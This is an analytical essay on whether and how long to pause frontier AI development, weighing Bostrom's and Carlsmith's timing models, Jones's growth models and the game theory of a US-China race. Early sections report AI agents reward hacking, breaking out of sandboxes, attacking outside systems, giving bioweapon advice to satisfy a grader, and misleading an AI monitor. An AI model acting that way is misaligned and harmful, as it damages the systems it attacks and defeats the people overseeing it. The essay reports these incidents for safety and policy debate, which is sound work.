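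LeCun's comparison with a cat is out of date, at least for the abilities that matter here, since hundreds of AI agents have now organised a break-in that lasted several days. His claim that human-level AI will need a different design from language models has held up better. If he is right, a disaster is further away than Amodei thinks. Research on present models might also reveal little about the systems that eventually matter, and a pause spent on that research would then achieve little.

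Carlsmith suggests asking people who dismiss the danger what would change their minds, and what they would then think of restraint. Agents that gain access nobody has granted seem to be the kind of evidence that could change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds, though one incident in a test is not enough.

### What has extra time achieved so far?

Anthropic has already tried something like a pause on a very small scale. Its developers use automatically scored practice tasks, called environments, for reinforcement learning. If a task has a flaw that lets a model score well by cheating, training rewards the cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In a fraction of its training runs, it had also accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning, which may teach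 a model to hide what it is doing.

In April the company froze all changes to these environments for roughly a month. Staff rebuilt the review process and found problems in over 10% of the environments then in use, including some that models could cheat and some that were broken. The company put those back into training only after fixing them.

A separate experiment suggests that this work mattered. Researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. None of the publicly available Claude models tested in the security simulations behaved as badly.

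The freeze is therefore fairly good evidence that safety staff can use extra time, although the evidence comes from the company that carried out the freeze. The freeze did not solve the problem. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings from automated monitors, and Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to the break-ins it later disclosed. The backlog would also return if the company kept producing environments faster than it could check them, which is an argument for a permanently slower pace rather than occasional month-long freezes.

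A month was enough to work through a backlog because the staff knew what to look for. Nobody knows how long other problems would take to solve. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and found no single cause. Scher and colleagues consider the field of alignment too immature to rely on. Developers cannot simply edit a model's weights to give it a particular goal, and nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice. Scher and colleagues think it could take decades before anyone can build superintelligence safely.

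### Does safety research need more capable models?

Someone can accept that safety research needs more time and still think that a pause would waste it. Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* made the best-known case for this in September 2023. Engineers almost never get a complicated system right at the first attempt, so they build it, see how it fails and correct it. Under the pause that campaigners then wanted, alignment researchers could have tested their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose thought developers could already align those models pretty well, and that new problems would appear only in stronger ones.

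As evidence, Belrose pointed to the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020. Alignment researchers then had no general-purpose AI to study, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments. Belrose called this period the last "pause" and judged the results poor. MIRI, the leading group at the time, had since admitted that its research had failed. Belrose also thought that alignment and capabilities were almost inseparable, since the main technique for making chatbots safer had also made them more useful. A ban on capabilities research could therefore hold back alignment too.

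Three years later, Amodei similarly wrote that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He says the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk.

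The incidents of 2026 partly bear out this objection to the 2023 letter. Nobody could have used GPT-4 to observe hundreds of agents cooperating across separate sandboxes. But the underlying fault was visible much earlier. OpenAI compares the agents' cheating to that of a program from about ten years ago, which learned to play a boat-racing game by collecting the same targets again and again instead of finishing the race. Researchers could have worked on the problem with quite weak systems, and some did. Developers still had not solved it by the time their models could break into other companies' systems.

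Events have weakened Belrose's case for optimism. One reason for that optimism was that training can adjust every number inside a neural network, so it should remove a secret harmful plan, because such a plan would not help the model earn approval. This argument holds only if harmful behaviour earns no reward. In the Hugging Face case, cheating earned rewards during training, and training strengthened it.

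Supporters of a pause argue that it would not waste time, partly because researchers can work on theory without new models. Few people have ever done so, which may explain the poor record before 2020, but nobody can show in advance that a larger effort would succeed. MIRI, which knows that record best, now puts its hopes in an international ban and does not expect its own theories to solve the problem in time.

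A better reply is that researchers have barely begun to understand existing models. Anthropic's inability to explain the behaviour of Mythos 5 is one example, and Amodei makes essentially the same point with his image of an almost endless gold mine. If existing models offer that much to study, researchers could spend a year or two on them while nobody trained anything stronger. Amodei's argument about research therefore supports a full pause at least as well as it supports pacing, so his case against a pause has to rest on his other reasons, such as competition with authoritarian states.

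A pause can also end in steps. If research on present models stalled, developers could train a somewhat more capable model, study it and pause again, which is close to the repeated restraint that Carlsmith prefers. This largely answers the objection in principle. Belrose doubted that a pause would end this way in practice, and expected decisions about ending it to become a political fight that had little to do with the state of safety research.

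These replies do not resolve the timing problem behind Alexander's "surgical pause". Researchers would learn more from a later pause, but it would leave less room for error. The objection was strong against a six-month pause at the level of GPT-4, but it is much weaker in late 2026, when developers have models that misbehave in ways they cannot fully explain. People who agree with Cotra that there may be no further warning have little reason to wait for models that are more useful to study.

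### Rival plans for the time gained

Supporters of restraint disagree about what researchers should do with the time. Amodei wants developers to study and align the models they have. Carlsmith puts most hope in automated alignment research, in which AI models do most or all of the work, because human researchers are too few and too slow for the harder versions of the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people are intelligent enough to solve alignment. They would use the time to make some people more intelligent and leave the problem to those people.

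| Use of the time | Likely length | What a pause would have to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Study and align present models | One or two years | Access to frontier models and enough compute for experiments |
| Automate alignment research | Several years, probably in stages | Capable AI models and a great deal of compute to run them |
| Enhance human researchers | More than a decade | Biological research, perhaps with help from AI |

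The lengths for the second and third plans follow Carlsmith's estimates, which are guesses about research that has hardly begun. He doubts that governments could sustain a pause for decades, which is one reason he prefers automation.

The obvious weakness of automating alignment research is that people would have to trust the AI models doing it. If those models reasoned as Mythos 5 did, they might accept a result because it completed the task, and persuade their supervisors to accept it too. The AI monitor that accepted Mythos 5's account of a simulation made an error of this kind. Carlsmith recognises the problem and treats safe automated researchers as the first thing to get right. Such researchers would not need to be superintelligent, so developers could in principle test them while people could still check their work.

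Human enhancement would require scientists to develop the methods, produce the enhanced people, and then wait while those people did the research at the speed of a human brain. Carlsmith also points out that more intelligent humans might seek power for themselves, as a misaligned AI might. A possible shortcut is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain accurate enough to preserve the person's abilities and motives. Emulated researchers could work faster than biological ones, and developers could run many copies. Carlsmith thinks the technology is far away, and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. Much more funding, or help from advanced AI, might shorten the wait considerably.

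The choice between these plans affects which pause to ask for. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, governments would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and restrict research on better algorithms, but people could keep using existing models. Researchers could study those models and use them as assistants, but could not train a more capable one to do alignment research, even if the existing models were slightly too weak for the job. Carlsmith would want the rules to allow that step once developers could show that it was safe. Yudkowsky and Soares need it less because their plan depends on better human researchers. They can accept a much stricter ban, as long as it lasts long enough for those researchers to grow up.

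## How much delay would be worth its cost?

Even if safety researchers used the time well, people would go on dying during a pause from diseases that advanced AI might have cured, and the living might stay poorer than they needed to be. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. The patient will die without surgery, but the surgery could also be fatal, so the patient has to decide whether to have it now or wait for a better surgeon.

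### What people would lose by waiting

About 62 million people die every year. Bostrom expects that an aligned superintelligence could help scientists cure all diseases and reverse ageing, which would prevent most of those deaths. If so, each year of delay could lead to up to 62 million more deaths. But delay could also save lives by making extinction less likely. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would therefore save more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point.

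Sixty-two million is an upper limit, correct only if superintelligence would prevent every death. A pause would also leave today's models in use, including in medical research. Carlsmith thinks narrower or less independent AI systems might provide many of the same benefits, though he expects less from them than campaigners such as Aguirre do.

The medical benefits are speculative because they depend on what superintelligence might be able to do. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a 0.05–0.08% chance of dying each year. If medicine could keep everyone at that level of risk, people would live for about 1,400 years on average. This calculation estimates the benefit of ending ageing, but it doesn't show whether superintelligence could end it, or how soon. Bostrom does not expect AI just short of superintelligence to lower death rates quickly, because new treatments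 have to pass long clinical trials and then reach people all over the world.

A one-year pause would postpone a cure for ageing by a year, even if slow trials meant that the cure arrived ten years after superintelligence. The pause would do much less harm if superintelligence never produced the cure, or if ordinary medicine found it first.

The economic benefits are just as uncertain. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI could raise economic growth to 10% a year, compared with the 2% the United States has averaged for 150 years. In that case, a one-year delay would leave people about 7% poorer at every later date than they would be without it. He chose 10% as a deliberately generous assumption and does not present it as a forecast.

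Jones also points out that AI is most likely to threaten human survival in the scenarios where it could also transform living standards. Someone who doubts that AI will become that capable should therefore expect both less danger and less benefit from cures.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without it, and another 1,400 with it if they survive the launch. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, their expected remaining life is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as x is below about 97%.

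That figure assumes superintelligence would defeat ageing. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The choice is also unrealistic, since people could launch superintelligence later, when it might be safer.

His next model therefore includes time. Before the launch, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life. After a successful launch, the chance falls to 0.07%. Safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year, so at 10% a year, a 20% risk would fall to 18% after one year. The best delay is the one that gives people the most expected years of life. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

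| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | Never launch |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

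The speed of safety progress usually matters more than the starting risk. Under the formula behind the table, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch and r is the rate at which the risk is falling. The starting risk does not appear in this expression, so it affects only how long the risk takes to fall that far.

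If research halves the risk each year, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to about 3%. Starting at 99% instead of 20% then lengthens the wait by little more than two years. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that it is best to launch at a risk of 69%. The starting risk still matters a great deal when it is close to the level at which it is best to launch. With a 10% yearly reduction, for example, the best delay is 8 months from a starting risk of 20%, but more than 9 years from 50%.

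Bostrom also tests how other assumptions affect the best length of delay. If people care less about the distant future, they should usually wait longer, because they give less weight to the centuries of life they might gain. They should wait less if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. The old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off would also shorten the delay.

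The most important change to the model in Nick Bostrom's "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" is to let the speed of safety research vary. Bostrom assumes that progress would be fastest just after developers had built the system, because researchers could then study it directly. In his scenarios, the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years, and it comes after developers have built the system but before they deploy it widely. Bostrom summarises this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", since it is often best to reach the point of pausing quickly.

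This advice is similar to Alexander's "surgical pause", and it depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has yet observed. Also, in the model, all the danger comes at launch. But in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, so a company might not be able to contain a finished superintelligence while researchers studied it.

Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mostly objected to its moral assumptions. One argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked everything for tiny chances of immortality and probably driven humanity extinct. In the same discussion, Bostrom replied that he would defend the focus on existing people only as one part of a more complicated view, not as the correct view overall.

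In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. That reading is only partly fair. The paper often favours reaching advanced AI sooner, but many of the delays in the table are longer than the six months that campaigners requested in 2023. Bostrom also writes that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy, partly because real pauses could go wrong in ways the models leave out.

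### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith accepts the basic trade-off but thinks waiting would do less harm, because he puts the average chance of dying at 0.75% a year rather than Bostrom's 2.5%. He thinks Bostrom's figure is too high by enough to matter, though he has not fully worked out why the two differ.

The main reason is probably that Bostrom assumes the chance of dying stays the same throughout life, when it is low for young people, who make up much of the world's population, and rises steeply later. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies a rate of about 0.75% a year. That rate is the better one to use for a pause of a few years, but during a pause of several decades, the people alive today would grow old and their death rate would rise well above it.

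The larger disagreement is about whether to count future people. Carlsmith calls it a "morally glaring omission" to ignore them when the whole future of humanity is at stake. Civilisation continues when individuals die, so for future generations the main risk of waiting is that some other disaster, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, ends civilisation first. He puts this risk at 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century, rounding up from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6%.

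With these two rates, Carlsmith concludes that a further year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 percentage points, for someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future, or 1 percentage point, for someone who cares mainly about people alive now. He thinks researchers could quite easily achieve such reductions each year for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades. He expects that a world that could coordinate perfectly would delay superintelligence by several years.

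The same reasoning counts against an indefinite pause. Once another year of research would lower the risk by less than 0.1 percentage points, waiting does more harm than good, even for future generations. Carlsmith therefore criticises advocates who would pause over a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast it was falling, or who would insist on something like a formal proof of safety before resuming. FLI's condition of "broad scientific consensus" could also make a pause last too long if scientists interpreted it very strictly.

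The risk of waiting could also change during a pause. The chance of another catastrophe could rise above 0.1% a year if existing AI models made it easier to create biological weapons, or fall below that if they helped people defend against pandemics.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how these numbers fit together. It is an illustration, and its starting risk and rates of progress are invented.

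Let P(t) be the risk of catastrophe if developers build superintelligence after t years. Let m be the yearly hazard that superintelligence would remove, such as the chance of dying from disease. The chance of reaching a good outcome is then

e^(−mt) × (1 − P(t)).

The first part is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that superintelligence turns out well. Waiting lowers the first and raises the second. It pays to keep waiting as long as

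−P′(t) > m(1 − P(t)),

where −P′(t) is the speed at which the risk is falling. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) explores the same trade-off. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

Suppose that the risk starts at 20% and halves every five years, and that m is 0.75%. At first the risk falls by about 2.8 percentage points a year, while the harm from waiting is only 0.6 points a year, so it is better to wait. The best time to build is after about ten years, when the risk is down to 5% and is falling by 0.7 points a year, which equals the harm from waiting another year.

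If the risk halves every h years and r = ln 2/h, the best delay is (1/r) × ln(P(0)(m + r)/m), or zero if that number is negative. The table gives the results for a starting risk, P(0), of 20%. Without delay, the chance of a good outcome would be 80% in every row.

| Yearly hazard (m) | Risk halves every | Best delay | Risk when built | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's death rate) | 5 years | 1.9 years | 15% | 81% |
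| 2.5% | 20 years | None | 20% | 80% |
| 0.75% (Carlsmith's death rate) | 5 years | About 10 years | 5% | 88% |
| 0.75% | 20 years | 3.4 years | 18% | 80% |
| 0.1% (other existential catastrophes) | 5 years | 24 years | 0.7% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 20 years | 57 years | 3% | 92% |

The best length of delay depends heavily on the choice of hazard. If the risk halves every five years, the best delay is about 2 years at Bostrom's death rate, 10 years at Carlsmith's, and 24 years for someone concerned only with the survival of civilisation. People who agree about the dangers of AI could therefore still disagree by decades about how long to wait.

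A pause does little for people alive now when progress on safety is slow. If 0.75% of them die each year, and the risk from AI starts at 20% and halves every 20 years, the best delay is 3.4 years, which improves their chance of a good outcome by only about 0.2 percentage points. Doubling the starting risk to 40% would lengthen any best delay that is already above zero by exactly one halving period, or 20 years in this case.

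The exact length of a pause matters less than the table may suggest. With a hazard of 0.75% and the risk halving every five years, any delay between 5 and 15 years gives at least an 86% chance of a good outcome. A delay of more than about 29 years would be worse than none. If the goal is the survival of civilisation, with a hazard of 0.1%, that limit is more than 200 years.

A much higher starting risk can justify waiting decades, even for people alive now. Someone as pessimistic as MIRI might put the starting risk at 95%. If that risk halved every 20 years and each year of waiting lost 0.75% of the benefit, the best delay would be 48 years.

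The example's biggest weakness is that nobody has measured P(0) or knows how fast it would fall. A smooth decline is also unlikely, because safety research may stall or need more capable models before it can continue. The example assumes that developers could build superintelligence from the start, that a pause would hold everywhere, and that it would end on the right date. It also assigns no value to the years before superintelligence and treats a good outcome as equally good whenever it comes.

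A fixed launch date also makes no use of what people learn while they wait. In a more elaborate model by Bostrom, researchers test the system as they make it safer. Developers launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Even crude tests improve the expected result, provided the people in charge act on them.

### Is faster growth worth a risk of extinction?

Jones asks how much risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth. The answer depends mainly on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth would make people only somewhat better off than they are now.

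In Jones's first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but brings a 1% chance of extinction. If γ is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk were 2%, they should not use the AI at all, for either value of γ. Jones says the yearly risks are "completely made up", so the useful result is how much the answer changes with the assumptions.

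His second model has a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt the AI. With γ at 2, they should accept a risk of at most 4.9% in return for 10% growth, and only 7.1% even for infinite wealth. If the AI also halved death rates, the limit for 10% growth would rise to 29%, because extra years of life do not lose value as extra money does. The case against delay is therefore much stronger if AI brings medical breakthroughs than if it only makes people richer.

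Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the highest acceptable risk of extinction. If AI only makes people richer, that limit falls towards zero, because extinction would destroy a long and valuable future. If AI also halves death rates, the limit can rise above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. The second result depends on adding up the well-being of everyone who will ever live. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction would be far worse, so they would accept less risk.

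These limits are little help in deciding how long to wait, because they come from comparing AI with no AI. Taking a 29% risk might be better than never having the technology, but much worse than waiting a few years and taking a 10% risk. Jones acknowledges that a delay may be best if safety work can lower the risk, but leaves this out of the calculations. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends the model to include pauses. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that some pause was best in certain cases.

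### Could slower progress increase the danger?

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that people who care about humanity's survival should usually want technology to advance faster. Suppose the world already has dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, and each stage of technology carries some chance of catastrophe every year. The total risk then depends on how long the world spends in each stage. If a dangerous stage carried a risk of 0.1% a year, spending 50 years in it would bring a total risk of about 5%, and passing through it twice as fast would halve that. If technology stopped advancing, the yearly risk would never go away and a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

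Wealth can strengthen this effect. Richer people have more to lose and can more easily afford safety, so the yearly risk may rise at first and then fall as the economy grows. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some have described a similar one for environmental damage. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

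This is a good argument against halting technology in general but a weaker one against pausing frontier AI, because the main result assumes that all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that it may be safer to advance protective technologies, such as vaccines, while holding back dangerous ones. A pause on frontier AI could do roughly that if other research continued.

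They also distinguish the risk of living with a technology, which is part of m in the worked example, from the risk of developing it, which is P(t). Their main result is about the first kind and is a reason to take the cost of waiting seriously. For the second kind, they find that going faster may not change the risk, because people would run the same dangerous experiment sooner. A pause could reduce that risk if researchers used the time to make the experiment safer.

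The hope that wealth will make the world safer also depends on governments acting to reduce risk. Carl Shulman, quoted in a discussion of the 2020 version of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that the paper treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the expected fall in risk. In practice, companies and governments decide separately, and each may gain from moving faster while everyone shares the danger.

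## Would rival countries race ahead?

A pause gives safety researchers more time only if nobody else builds superintelligence in the meantime. In September 2026, three senior US officials said that China would gain from an American slowdown. House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). President Trump wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He added in a social media post that China would be the main winner of a slowdown (*Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*,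 2026).

### The case that China would win

Someone can fear superintelligence as much as any campaigner and still accept this argument. A version that grants the danger has four steps:

1. The first country to build superintelligence and keep control of it will gain a decisive military and economic advantage.
2. Chinese developers are close enough to get there first if American developers stop.
3. China would not stop just because the United States had.
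4. An American pause would therefore leave the danger of extinction in place and add the danger of Chinese dominance.

The danger of extinction might even grow if Chinese developers took less care than American ones. To support the third step, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited a plan announced by Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, to work towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). The plan is good evidence that a large Chinese company would carry on if only Americans stopped, but it is much weaker evidence of what the Chinese government would do if the United States offered a treaty.

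The second step depends on the size of the American lead, and the published estimates are crude. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) describes an interview in which Bessent put Chinese models at "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) also quotes JPMorgan's view that two Chinese models released in the summer, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, had come close to the American frontier.

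None of these estimates gives the lead in months, which is the number that matters for a pause. A gap of a few percent on a test could take weeks or years to close, depending on how hard the remaining questions are. The estimates also compare released models, and American companies have stronger ones that they have not released, so the lead in research could be larger than the lead in products.

### Stopping alone, spending a lead and stopping together

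The four steps are a much stronger argument against a long unilateral pause than against what Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". If American companies were nine months ahead, they could spend six of those months on safety and still be in front. But nobody knows how large the lead is, and a country that overestimated its lead would find out too late. A lead of some months is also much shorter than the years of slowdown that Lifland thinks necessary. Carlsmith adds that if every developer speeds up to gain a lead it can use later, they may all end up with little lead.

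Johnson and Bessent would both allow companies to slow down voluntarily. Johnson said that AI companies did not need the government to slow them down, and that "if they want to slow it down, they should". When an interviewer asked Bessent about executives who feared losing control of their models, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down." These answers are hard to reconcile with the warnings about China, because a Chinese company would gain just as much from a voluntary American slowdown as from a compulsory one. The two positions are consistent only if both men expect any voluntary slowdown to be short, or do not expect one at all.

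The prospects for a mutual pause depend on what each country would gain by refusing to sign or by cheating.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Journalists and AI executives usually describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in game theory where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. If the race is like that, promises to cooperate are worthless without outside enforcement.

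A stag hunt is a more hopeful model. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Each hunter should stay if they trust the other to stay, because half a stag is better than a hare, but should go after the hare if they expect the other to leave. Both staying and both leaving are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on whether the hunters trust each other.

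Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, and gives a two-country example. If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise your country shapes the world order. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival shapes it. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10% and the two countries share power in some way.

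Extinction counts as 0, a world order led by your own country as 1, and a shared order as w. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and restraint is worth 0.9w. Restraint is therefore better when w is greater than about 0.56.

If the rival rushes, rushing is your better option too. Holding back gives you 0.4v, where v is the value to you of an order led by the rival, and this is at most 0.4. Rushing gives you some chance of coming first, which is worth 0.5, and you still get 0.4v if you come second.

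The example is a stag hunt when w is above 0.56 and a prisoner's dilemma when it is below. Carlsmith does not assign numbers to the political outcomes, so the values in the next table are illustrative. They assume that a shared order is worth halfway between the other two outcomes, and that each country has an even chance of winning if both rush. The last column shows how sure a country would have to be that its rival will hold back before it made sense to do the same.

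| Value of a rival-led order (v) | Value of a shared order (w) | Restraint, if the rival holds back | Rushing, if the rival holds back | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | Rushing is always better |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 46% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.5 | 23% |

Much of the disagreement about China depends on v, the value of a Chinese-led order relative to an American one. Taken literally, Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter implies that Chinese dominance would be as bad as extinction, and someone who believes that should race. Someone who thinks a Chinese-led order would be a fifth as good as an American one should already prefer a mutual pause, but only with strong evidence that China is complying. The worse a Chinese-led order looks, the more a treaty depends on inspections that could catch cheating early.

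The example may also overstate the case for racing, because it assumes that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith points out that a second project could add its own danger. If both countries built superintelligence and their failures were independent, the chance of surviving both would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Rushing after a rival would then be worth at most 0.2, so holding back would be better whenever v was above 0.5, even if the rival did not hold back.

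Expecting a rival country to race can also cause it to race. If American leaders say that China will obviously defect, Chinese leaders have more reason to expect the United States to race, and therefore more reason to race themselves. Carlsmith therefore thinks it is a mistake to rule out cooperation before anyone has seriously offered it.

### When would a moratorium serve a country's own interest?

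Roussel and colleagues built a more detailed model to answer this question. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with FLI, which campaigns for a prohibition. In the model, two countries each choose once between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, and pausing, with no risk. The 15% comes loosely from surveys of AI researchers. Racing makes a country faster, so it raises the chance of winning against a rival that pauses. Four quantities determine the best choice:

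- the capability gap, which determines how likely the leading country is to win when both make the same choice;
- the winner's advantage, W, from 0 if the loser shares fully in the benefits to 1 if the winner takes everything;
- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, C, measured against the benefit of a safe win, so that a C of 2 means a catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good;
- the technological uncertainty, σ, which makes the result depend less on who is ahead.

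In this model, a catastrophe can be worse than losing the race (C can be greater than 1). This is the main difference from an older model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, and it makes a pause possible without enforcement.

Let s be the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), let L be a country's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let B = (1 − s)/σ. If its rival pauses, a country should pause too when

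C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1.

If its rival races, it should pause only when

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1.

The table applies these formulas to two evenly matched countries, for the three combinations of W and σ that Roussel and colleagues plot.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
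| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both countries race if they think a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, where each would pause only if it expected the other to pause too. Above 8.9 times, each would pause whatever the other did. More uncertainty, or a smaller prize for the winner, makes a pause easier to reach.

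A comfortable lead makes the leading country more willing to pause and its rival less willing, which matters for American policy. Suppose that W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice. The leader would then pause once C reached about 1.4, even if its rival raced. The rival would not pause until C reached about 3.6, because racing is its best hope of catching up. Between those values, the leader pauses and the rival races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

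Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest, and that governments may be closer to that point than most people assume. The first conclusion follows from their model, but the second relies on weaker evidence: open letters, opinion polls in which most Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and a series of government measures. These began in October 2023 with an American executive order on AI safety. A month later, 28 countries signed a declaration on the dangers of frontier AI at a summit in Britain. Very little of this evidence concerns the people who would decide on a moratorium, and almost none concerns China.

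The paper acknowledges several simplifications. Real governments make this choice repeatedly, can settle for something between a pause and a race, and face elections. More than two countries may eventually be able to build superintelligence, which would probably make a pause harder. The loser might also still build its own system after the race.

Another problem is that in the model, when both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, and does so without risk. This is closer to slow, perfectly careful development than to the open-ended prohibition FLI wants. If care only reduced the risk instead of removing it, a pause would be worth less to both countries.

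### If one side does not believe in the danger

In this model, both countries consider a catastrophe equally bad. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for later work, but such differences may be the biggest obstacle. Carlsmith warns that a country whose leaders do not believe in the danger may rush regardless of what others do, and may not even want a deal for everyone to slow down.

Carlsmith's example can show why a rival might refuse to hold back. Suppose its leaders think the risk of extinction is 1% however fast anyone goes. If your country holds back, they value rushing at 0.99 and restraint at 0.99w, where w is the value to them of a shared order and 1 is the value of an order they lead. They will rush unless a shared order is just as good for them. Your country, which fears a 50% risk, should then rush too. Inspectors would not help, because the rival has no reason to sign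 an agreement. Your country would have to change the rival's mind, offer it something else it wants, or threaten it.

Moderate concern about extinction may not be enough to make a government hold back either. A government that values a shared order at 0.75 should hold back only if it thinks rushing carries a risk of extinction above 25%, even if restraint would remove that risk completely. Many people who take extinction seriously put the chance lower than that. This threshold is based on valuing extinction at zero, and would be lower for a government that thought extinction far worse than defeat.

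In September 2026, public statements by the American and Chinese presidents suggested that the United States took the danger of AI less seriously than China did, the opposite of what American critics of a pause usually claim. Trump said that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts his repeated dismissals with the more measured tone of Xi Jinping, who said that AI must develop under human control.

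A sentence in a summit speech is weak evidence of what Xi believes, because it doesn't commit him to anything. Bessent thinks the Chinese government has begun to worry about its own companies' models, which anyone can download and adapt. He told Axios about an incident in which Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. China's leaders also have fears that have little to do with extinction. The country's spy chief warned in September that opponents could use AI for "cognitive" warfare against the government. A government that fears losing control of information has some reason to restrain AI, but it may want quite different rules from one that fears losing control of the technology.

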